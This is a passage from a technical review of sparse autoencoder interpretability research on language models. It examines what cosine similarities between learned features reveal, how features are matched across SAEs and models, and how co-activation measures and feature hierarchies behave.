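| Second coordinate divided by 10 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.08) | (2, 10) | 2 and 2 | 0.99 |
| First coordinate minus 0.75 times the second | (1, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (2, 2.5) | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The four networks give the same output for every input, but the features are nearly identical by cosine in one version and at right angles in another. A suitable matrix can produce any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave all cosines unchanged.

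The problem remains with an SAE. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one can transform its encoder and decoder along with the hidden states so that every feature keeps its activations. This changes the decoder cosines but not the co-activation similarity. A new SAE trained on the transformed states might learn different features, though, because its training loss measures reconstruction error in the new coordinates.

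Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that training can leave cosines undetermined. They studied linear models that recommend items, such as films, to users. Each user and each item has a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. One common training objective includes a penalty that depends only on the size of these predictions. Stretching one coordinate of all the item vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of all the user vectors by the same factor can change the cosines between items, but it leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged.

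Steck and colleagues remark that in one version of a model with as many dimensions as items, the cosine between any two different items is exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and the cosines between items varied widely between permitted scalings.

### Why training may still favour some coordinates

Many real networks allow fewer changes of coordinates. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have normalisation layers that rescale each hidden state to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. A rotation doesn't change the length of a hidden state, but stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different states by different factors. In the second row of the table, Monday still has length 1 while Tuesday has length 8.02. If a normalisation layer scales both to length 1,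 the weights (2, 0.1) give 2 for Monday but only 0.25 for Tuesday, so they no longer undo the stretching.

How much freedom remains depends on where in the network one measures. Standard attention layers compare vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. One can transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, leaving the dot products and the main hidden states unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore change without changing what the model computes. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines and so could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

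Training also treats networks with identical outputs differently. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. If the directions in the table are an earlier layer's weights, the sum over that layer and the next is 7 for the original version and about 69, 105 and 12 for the others, so weight decay favours the original. Gradient descent takes different steps when the coordinates are stretched. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, takes different steps even when they are only rotated.

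Steck and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect in their linear models. When they penalised user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does, the cosines became unique. They left open whether these cosines were the best measure of semantic similarity. A penalty on large weights selects coordinates that keep the weights small, and these may not reflect meaning, although they can when features are correlated, as in the clusters of words.

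Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but they argue that any more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs. In the toy models, the angles are stable when the inputs are strongly correlated but vary between runs when the inputs are uncorrelated.

### Choosing an inner product that respects concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) replaces the ordinary dot product for comparing features, because that product depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In the last step of a language model, the probability of each possible next word $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector for the context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for $y$. Training depends on the vectors only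 through these probabilities, so it doesn't single out one set of coordinates.

In their framework, a concept is something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and its direction comes from pairs of words that differ only in that respect. The direction for male to female comes from differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't change in both ways at once.

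A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal, that is, have an inner product of zero. To compute one, Park and colleagues assume that such an inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent. Knowing that a word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. These assumptions lead to a family of inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

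$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Changing coordinates by $A$ turns it into $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(Au)^\top \big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1} (Av) = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

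If we stretch a coordinate by a factor of 10, its variance grows by a factor of 100, and the formula divides by that variance. This solves the problem of coordinates, but which member of the family to use is still a convention. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for singling one out.

They tested the formula on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For 26 of the concepts, differences between matching words pointed in a common direction much more consistently than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but related ones, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages, had clearly larger inner products.

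Adding the male-to-female vector to the context vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. This result is weaker as separate evidence than it looks, because at the model's last step such an addition changes the log-odds of two words by exactly the dot product of the added vector with the difference between their word vectors. For vectors built with this formula, that dot product is again the causal inner product.

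The near-zero values are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's vectors, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and dividing by the covariance can itself push directions towards right angles. The larger values among related concepts are better evidence that the inner product reflects something about language.

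The method covers only some of what SAE features represent. It needs concepts with two values and pairs of single tokens that differ in just one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness, for example, has no such pairs. Park and colleagues later extended the approach to categories such as "animal" in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The original work doesn't address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs.

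Even where it applies, a causal inner product doesn't measure difference in meaning. It makes two concepts orthogonal when each can vary freely of the other, and its definition doesn't specify the angle between concepts that can't, such as Monday and Tuesday.

### What to expect from angles in a trained model

Theory gives some reason to expect angles in a trained model to reflect the statistics of its data, especially when the model has to fit many correlated features into few dimensions. But the angle between two features may be small because they occur in the same contexts, as with December and Christmas, or because of the coordinates in which the network happens to store its hidden states. Features that are close in meaning, such as two months, can also be at right angles if the network has room for both. A cosine therefore means little on its own and has to be compared with the cosines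 of other pairs in the same model and with independent evidence about what the features represent.

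## Evidence from the directions of features in trained models

In trained language models, features with similar directions are often related. The converse is much less reliable, because related features can have directions nearly at right angles, and many features in one SAE have no close counterpart in another SAE trained on the same model.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on hidden states from the middle of the model. For a few chosen features, they looked up the other features that had the highest decoder cosine with each one and described what those were active on.

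Templeton and colleagues concluded that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The nearest neighbours of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. The features around one for immunology formed separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques. Near a feature for inner conflict, features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles and farther from those for guilt and reluctance.

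These neighbourhoods seem to reflect relatedness rather than similarity. Alcatraz is not similar to a bridge, but the same guidebooks mention both. A measure of similarity should have ranked other bridges first. The immunology neighbourhood also had a cluster for legal and social immunity, which shares a word with the medical topic but is only loosely analogous in meaning. So two features may be neighbours because they share a place, a subject or a word.

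The evidence consists of three neighbourhoods that the researchers chose and described, without a score or a comparison with randomly chosen features. Looking up the nearest features can show that close features tend to be related, but it misses any related features that are far away.

### Decoder directions or encoder weights

Anthropic bases its neighbourhoods on decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives two reasons for preferring these to encoder weights, both related to the pressure towards sparsity.

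Hidden states in a transformer cluster around a common mean direction. A feature whose encoder weights pointed close to that direction would be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity requirement prevents. Encoder weights therefore end up almost perpendicular to the mean, whatever their features represent.

The other reason is that training already removes features with duplicate encoders. Features with the same encoder weights always activate together and equally strongly, and a sparsity penalty favours merging them, as the earlier constructions showed. This pressure does not apply to two features with the same decoder direction but different encoders, so such duplicates can survive.

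The second argument also requires the two features to have the same threshold, since otherwise one may be active where the other is not. As evidence that decoder directions reflect meaning, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between the cosine similarity of features' decoder directions and the similarity of their written explanations. It doesn't report the same correlation for encoders, so the test can't show that decoders do better.

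In one of the paper's examples, the decoder cosine reflects two features' similar effect on the model's output but not how rarely they are active together. The features come from an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74 and their encoder cosine is 0.21. In a sample of text, the first was active at 316 positions, the second at 57, and both at only 7. Adding either feature's direction to the hidden state raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount.

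The words "the" and "whose" can fill the same slot before a noun, so here the decoder cosine reflects a paradigmatic relation that the encoder cosine mostly does not. The paper counts pairs above 0.7 as redundant, but neither of these features could replace the other. Deleting the feature for "whose" would not make the feature for "the" active in its place. In a broader analysis of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features were active at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs, and in another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly at positions where the other was also active. Two features with a high decoder cosine add nearly the same thing to the hidden state, which makes them redundant in only one respect.

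### When two features count as the same

Researchers also use cosines to decide whether two SAEs have found the same feature, though they have to choose a threshold to do so. Both SAEs describe the same hidden states in the same coordinates, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates is less of a problem than in comparisons between different models.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder weights and once on decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cos
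ine similarities were at least 0.7.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, used a simpler rule. They called a feature in the larger SAE novel if its highest decoder cosine with any feature in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, extended the work to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and to two SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

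*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* used the same threshold for SAEs trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and counted a feature as persistent if every larger SAE had a match for it.

| Source | Comparison | Cosines that had to reach 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two random starts, Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
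| Paulo and Belrose | Two random starts, Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | SAEs of equal size, GPT-2 Small | Decoder | 94% |
| Bussmann and Leask | 1,536 features against 768, GPT-2 Small | Decoder | 57% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 features against each of five larger SAEs, two embedding models | Decoder | 73% and 69% |

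The gap between 94% and 30% reflects how the SAEs were built at least as much as what the models represent. Leask and colleagues used small SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on activations, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used larger TopK SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose varied the design, agreement across random starts was higher for SAEs with a penalty. It fell as they added features or let more be active at once, and rose with longer training. Matching each feature with its nearest neighbour instead of requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

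The share of features without a match fell only slowly with more runs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

The cosine threshold for a match also differs between models. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 for GPT-2 somewhat arbitrary, although it was roughly the point at which adding a feature to the smaller SAE began to do more harm than good. Leask and colleagues found this point at 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B, so a pair of features with a cosine of 0.5 would count as a match in Gemma but not in GPT-2.

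Features from two different SAEs tend to have similar activations when the cosine between them is high. For pairs above 0.5 between the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.87 between decoder cosine and the similarity of the features' activations. Pairs within a single SAE, such as the ones for "the" and "whose", may behave differently because a second feature with the same direction, active in the same places, would be redundant. Two separate SAEs, by contrast, each have to represent whatever is present at a position.

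### New meanings and new directions

A feature without a match may represent something the other SAE missed, or the same information along a different direction. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish these cases, so Bussmann and Leask tested what each feature of the larger SAE contributes. They added its 1,536 features one at a time to the 768-feature SAE and measured how well the smaller SAE then reconstructed the hidden states. If the smaller SAE already represents a feature's information, adding the feature counts that information twice, and the error should rise.

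Of the 657 features below the threshold, which were labelled novel, 628 reduced the error, so a low cosine was a good sign of missing information. A high cosine was a weaker sign that nothing was missing, because 281 of the 879 features above the threshold also reduced the error. Across both groups, the threshold classified about 80% of features correctly.

One of the novel features was active on "make sure". The smaller SAE, which has 768 features, had an average squared error of 3.29 where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. This gap is about twice as large as in the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE did lose information about the phrase. The three features in the smaller SAE closest to the novel one were active on "suggest" and "note", on "surely" and "no doubt", and on "protect" and "security". Their cosines with it were 0.30 to 0.35, far below the threshold. All three have some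 connection with making sure, so an SAE can evidently have features related to a concept without having one that represents it.

A new direction can also be a mixture of old ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with separate features for colours and shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each combination, such as "blue square". Sparsity favours the combined features because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and the new direction is an equal mixture of them, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which just counts as a match. An equal mixture of three such directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with each, so it would count as novel even though it is made entirely of directions the small SAE already has.

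To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from, on average, about four of its 2,304 components. The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

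The components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but they do carry information. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini correctly picked that feature's description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The cosine between two feature directions does not show what the features have in common, which matters when reading it as a distance in meaning. Suppose two directions each consist of four perpendicular components of equal size and share one component. Their cosine is 0.25 whether the shared component is a nationality or a first letter.

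To study unmatched features, Paulo and Belrose also had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. Features that recurred in more runs scored better on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was paired with in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

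A run can therefore lack an interpretable feature that another run has. It is less clear how often unmatched features differ this much in meaning, because Paulo and Belrose chose examples with a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the other. Pairing single features also can't show whether several features in the second run jointly cover the court citations. Some evidence for this kind of overlap appears in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that individual features often fail to recur between runs, but the subspaces they span (all the directions that can be built from them) largely recur.

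### Related features at right angles

Related features do not always have similar directions, and their directions can be less similar in a larger dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports this for features for word beginnings, such as "a", "ab" and "ap", in SAEs trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2. Across 231 pairs, the median decoder cosine was 0.144 with 32,768 features and 0.008 with 131,072. Even features for closely related prefixes, such as "ap" and "ad", can have a negative cosine.

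The paper explains this with a theory in which each hidden state is a sum of a few basic features, or "atoms". A small SAE doesn't have enough features to represent every atom separately, so it mixes atoms that often occur together. To illustrate this, the paper treats the features of the largest SAE as atoms and expresses the directions from smaller SAEs in terms of them. In the SAE with 2,048 features, two of these directions were approximately

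$$d_{\text{ab}} \approx 0.85\,a_{\text{ab}} + 0.36\,a_{\text{a}}, \qquad d_{\text{ap}} \approx 0.84\,a_{\text{ap}} + 0.34\,a_{\text{a}}$$

Here $a_{\text{a}}$ is the atom for words starting with "a", and $a_{\text{ab}}$ and $a_{\text{ap}}$ are the atoms for the longer prefixes. If the atoms are at right angles, the common part contributes 0.36 × 0.34, or about 0.12, to the cosine. In the largest SAE, "a" has a separate feature, the other features lose the common part, and their cosine drops to about zero, even though the spelling of the words hasn't changed.

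The paper applies the same reasoning to the neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet. On this account, the features for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge have similar directions because both contain an atom for the San Francisco area. Templeton and colleagues also observed that one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which fits this account. If the theory is right, these cosines should fall once an SAE has enough features and is allowed to use enough of them at once, but nobody has yet shown this for Claude.

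The evidence for the theory has its own gaps. The larger SAE had four times as many features, but it could also use 128 of them per text instead of 64, so the drop in the median can't be attributed to dictionary size alone. The number of active features probably matters. In the smaller SAEs, the feature for "a" at first stopped covering many of the words with longer prefixes, but this effect disappeared when the researchers let those SAEs use as many features per text as the largest. The prefixes are also related by spelling, and the results might not apply to features for related places or ideas. The embedding models represent whole texts, whereas most work on SAEs concerns hidden states at single tokens.

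Even a perfect dictionary would leave some cosines undetermined. Suppose a feature for jazz is active only when a feature for music is, as in a hierarchy that the researchers found in their largest Gemini SAE. Let $a_m$ and $a_j$ be the two directions, and $z_m$ and $z_j$ the activations. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_m a_m + z_j a_j = (z_m + \lambda z_j)\,a_m + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_m)$$

The right-hand side describes the same hidden state with a different direction for jazz. If $a_m$ and $a_j$ are at right angles, the cosine between music and the new jazz direction is $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is −0.71, and both features are still active in the same places.

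If music is always more strongly active than jazz, $\lambda = -1$ is also possible, and the cosine becomes +0.71. A penalty on the sum of activations favours this version, because the sum falls from $z_m + z_j$ to about $z_m + 0.41 z_j$ once all directions have length one. If $z_m$ and $z_j$ are equal, the music feature no longer activates on jazz, which is a case of feature absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so a higher cosine doesn't improve its objective while both features stay active. The training objective can therefore change the cosine between a broad feature and a special case of it without changing what either feature represents.

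### Chance and shared components

As with the concept directions in LLaMA-2, a small cosine may be due to chance. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.018 for the 3,072-dimensional Gemini embeddings. The median of 0.144 for the prefix features is eight times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The later median of 0.008 is less than half a standard deviation, so a single pair with that cosine would be indistinguishable from two random directions. But the median of 231 random pairs would typically differ from zero by only about 0.0015, so the features as a group may still tend slightly to point the same way.

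Searching for a nearest neighbour raises the cosine expected by chance, because it picks the highest of many cosines. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, the closest of 768 random directions to a given one would have a cosine of about 0.12, and the closest of 32,768 about 0.15. The neighbours of "make sure" have cosines of 0.30 to 0.35, well above both. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore be strong evidence that two directions have something in common, even though every study in the table would count the pair as unmatched.

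Random directions are a fair baseline only if the feature directions don't share a common component. If every decoder direction has a cosine of 0.5 with some common direction, that shared component adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the cosine of every pair, whether or not the features are related. An SAE's fixed offset can absorb a component that is the same in every hidden state, but not one that varies from token to token.

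The most extreme components of this sort come from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates of the hidden state at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan studied their effect on SAEs trained on the middle layers of ten language models. They found that the first principal component, the direction along which the hidden states vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variation.

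Delisle and Tan define a feature's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and the first principal component. If two features both have alignment $a$ and point the same way along that component, it adds $a$ to their cosine. Most features had an alignment below 0.01, so the effect on their cosines was negligible. The alignment was larger for 38 to 106 features in each model, about 1% of those in use. Two of these features that point the same way and have an alignment of 0.3 would gain 0.3 in cosine, however unrelated they were otherwise.

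More seriously, these features failed to match across random starts. At a threshold of 0.7, at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in another run. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so it can rebuild the dominant component from many different sets of features whose remaining parts cancel out, and each run learns a different set. The low cosines here arise because different sets of features add up to the same direction, so they are not evidence that the runs found different concepts.

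Delisle and Tan also ranked features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions, and the same features dominate this ranking. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features had a counterpart in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. When they removed the dominant component before training and added it back afterwards, the share among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on activations raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%.

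Even with the dominant component removed, only 44% to 68% of all features had a counterpart, so neither the massive activations nor the cancelling features explain most of the mismatch between runs.

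## Evidence from features that are active together

Activation-based measures compare features only by where they are active, which decoder cosines ignore. They therefore also work for features from different models, whose directions have no common coordinates. To compute one, researchers must choose a sample of text, a rule for when a feature counts as active and a unit to count, such as the token or the document. Each of these choices can change which features appear close.

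### Overlap and correlation

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. A feature for court proceedings is active at 20 of them, and a feature for legal register is active at 80. Both are active together at 16.

| | Legal register active | Legal register inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court proceedings active | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Court proceedings inactive | 64 | 916 | 980 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

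Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens at which both features are active, divided by the number at which at least one is. Here it is 16/(16 + 4 + 64), or 0.19. The phi coefficient compares the overlap with what chance would produce:

$$\phi = \frac{16 \times 916 - 4 \times 64}{\sqrt{20 \times 980 \times 80 \times 920}} \approx 0.38$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two variables, one for each feature, that are 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Its numerator is the product of the two cells where the features agree minus the product of the two cells where they differ. If the features were independent, they would both be active on 1.6 tokens on average, and phi would be zero. Co-activation similarity, which doesn't correct for chance, is 16/√(20 × 80) = 0.40 for the same data.

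Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five overlap measures, including these two. The other three give quite different values for the table:

- The Dice coefficient, which divides the shared tokens by the average of the two totals, is 0.32.
- The overlap coefficient, which divides them by the smaller total, is 0.80.
- Simple matching, the share of tokens at which the features are both active or both inactive, is 0.93.

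Simple matching is a poor guide for sparse features, because most pairs are inactive together almost everywhere. Two unrelated features with the frequencies in the table would score 0.90.

Counts also leave out how strongly a feature is active. Suppose that "legal register" has strength 3 at the 16 shared tokens and strength 1 at the other 64, while "court proceedings" always has strength 1. The correlation between their activations is then 0.74 instead of 0.38, although the counts in the table are the same. A correlation of strengths depends mostly on the tokens where the features are strongest.

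When features are rare, these measures barely distinguish features that exclude each other from features that are unrelated. If features for Monday and Tuesday are each active at 10 of the 1,000 tokens, and never at the same one, phi is −0.01. For two unrelated features it would be 0.

### Tokens, passages and documents

As with co-activation similarity, counting over wider units brings Monday and Tuesday closer. If we divide the text into 50 passages of 20 tokens, each feature might be active in 8 passages, with both active in 6 of them. Phi is then (6 × 40 − 2 × 2)/(8 × 42), or 0.70, and Jaccard similarity is 6/10.

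Two features that are active at the same token respond to the same piece of text, which suggests that they may have the same meaning. If they are active in the same document but at different tokens, they may share only its topic.

Two features being active on the same token is stronger evidence that they are close in meaning when they come from different SAEs, because each SAE may have learned its own version of the same feature. Training tends to merge duplicates within one SAE, so features in the same SAE that often share a token probably represent different aspects of it, such as which word it is and what language it belongs to.

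### Matching features between models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for features with similar activations in SAEs trained on two one-layer models. They took the matches as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of matching as a first step in testing whether two models arrange their features in similar ways, even if the individual directions differ. For most comparisons, they ran 22,500 or 30,000 tokens of web text through both models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The models had to split text into the same tokens so that activations could be compared at the same positions.

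Lan and colleagues then compared the decoder directions of the paired features in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear transformations that make the two sets of directions correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the resulting correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all the features within each model and checks whether these distances fall in the same order in both models.

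Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA gave 0.195, against 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but only RSA compares distances between features, and a rank correlation of 0.195 is weak. The distance between two features in one model helps only slightly in predicting the distance between their counterparts in the other.

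The agreement also held within some topics. Lan and colleagues took 24 pairs of emotion-related features from two small Pythia models and got an SVCCA score of 0.83. Shuffling the pairs within this group lowered the average score to 0.15, so the similarity between the models went beyond where emotions as a whole are located. The result was less clear for 21 pairs of country-related features from two Gemma models, which scored 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs (p = 0.07).

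These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and required the rest to share at least one word among their five top tokens. They also removed pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 20% of pairs usually remained, and discarding the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. Close agreement in activity did not guarantee agreement in geometry, as they mention that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

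### Clusters of features that occur in the same passages

In related work on a single model, Li and colleagues asked whether features that occur in the same passages also have similar directions. The formulas don't determine the answer, which depends on what the model and the SAE have learned.

Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On average, 41 features were active at each token. They took 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, papers and other sources, and divided them into blocks of 256 tokens, using at most four blocks from each document. They counted two features as occurring together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block.

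Li and colleagues used these counts to compute an overlap score for every pair of features. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides items into groups so that high scores fall mostly within groups. The clustering used no information about directions. They call the resulting groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

To find out what kind of text each group responded to, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which group had the largest share of its features active in each block. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other mainly on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. All five overlap measures produced a group for code and mathematics.

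Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether these groups correspond to regions of decoder space. First, they clustered the features again by decoder cosine, measured how well one grouping predicts the other, and compared the result with what they got after randomly shuffling the cosine cluster labels. The match was 954 standard deviations above chance. Second, they trained a linear classifier on the directions of 80% of the features to predict each feature's group, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with that for random directions. This result was 74 standard deviations above chance. Phi gave the best match between groups and directions in both tests.

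Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But the number of standard deviations measures how confident we can be that a link exists, not how strong it is. With thousands of features, even a modest link can be many standard deviations from chance. The groups are also very coarse. If 16,000 features fall into three groups, most pairs within a group have little in common beyond the kind of document they occur in.

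Li and colleagues also found some evidence at a finer scale. Among each feature's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, closer neighbours tended to have a higher phi coefficient, though the tendency was weaker at the model's first layer than in the middle. This supports the toy models' prediction that features which occur together can end up close to each other, but it doesn't establish that the language model itself uses this arrangement. The SAE might also have mixed something common to all code documents into many of its code features, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes for features related to San Francisco.

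Li and colleagues had less success with precise relations between individual features. They searched for sets of four that form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to do, and at first found mostly noise. To see why, they examined the model's hidden states for pairs of words such as countries and capitals. Word length was the largest source of variation in the differences between paired words' hidden states. Austria is to Vienna as Switzerland is to Bern, but "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names.

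The parallelograms became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis removed such irrelevant directions. This method chooses the projection that best separates known groups relative to the variation within them, so some improvement was expected. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about small differences in distance, which may reflect something as superficial as word length.

### Feature families in paper abstracts

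The largest unit used for counting how often features are active together is the whole document. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors that each represent one scientific abstract, with 272,000 abstracts from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning. A feature is either active or inactive for the whole abstract, so there are no token positions to compare.

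They used the counts to look for "feature families", each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children. For each pair of features, they divided the number of abstracts in which both were active by the number in which the first was active. Unlike Jaccard similarity or phi, this share depends on the order of the two features. In the legal example, it is 16/20 = 0.8 when "court proceedings" comes first and 16/80 = 0.2 when "legal register" comes first, which fits the idea that "court proceedings" is more specific.

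O'Neill and colleagues ignored shares below 0.1 and connected the features by their strongest links, leaving out any link that would close a loop. They then pointed each link from the more frequently active feature to the less frequent one. A family is a feature at the top and every feature below it that the links lead to. To find smaller, overlapping families, they removed the parents and repeated the process.

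The typical family had five to seven members. In astrophysics, parents and children occurred together 7 to 12 times as often as children did with one another. In machine learning, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method itself raises these ratios somewhat, because leaving out loops tends to discard the weaker links between children. A ratio of 11 is much higher than one would expect from that alone, but 1.2 is not good evidence of a hierarchy.

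Two child features in the same family may rarely be active together, so their direct overlap is low, but both overlap with their parent feature. One could therefore compare two features by which other features each is active with, much as Sahlgren compares words by their neighbours. Features for Monday and Tuesday might be close on this measure even if they are never active at the same token.

The features in a family may still share only a topic. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write a joint description of each family and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's features. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 to 0.86, so the descriptions were informative. But the families contained only features that were already easy to describe, and only 23% to 41% of all features belonged to a family that passed the researchers' quality thresholds.

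### Splitting

Hierarchies cause a problem for activation-based distances, because the similarity between a broad feature and a narrow one depends on how common the narrow one is. Suvorikova and colleagues derive this dependence for feature splitting. In their model, a broad feature in one SAE has activation $z$, and several narrow features in another SAE divide its inputs. Each narrow feature has activation $z$ on its own share of the inputs and is inactive elsewhere.

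Suvorikova and colleagues call a feature's average squared activation its energy. Let $m$ be the energy of the broad feature and $m_i$ that of one narrow feature. The two activations are equal wherever the narrow feature is active, so their average product is just $m_i$, and the co-activation similarity is

$$\rho = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\, m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

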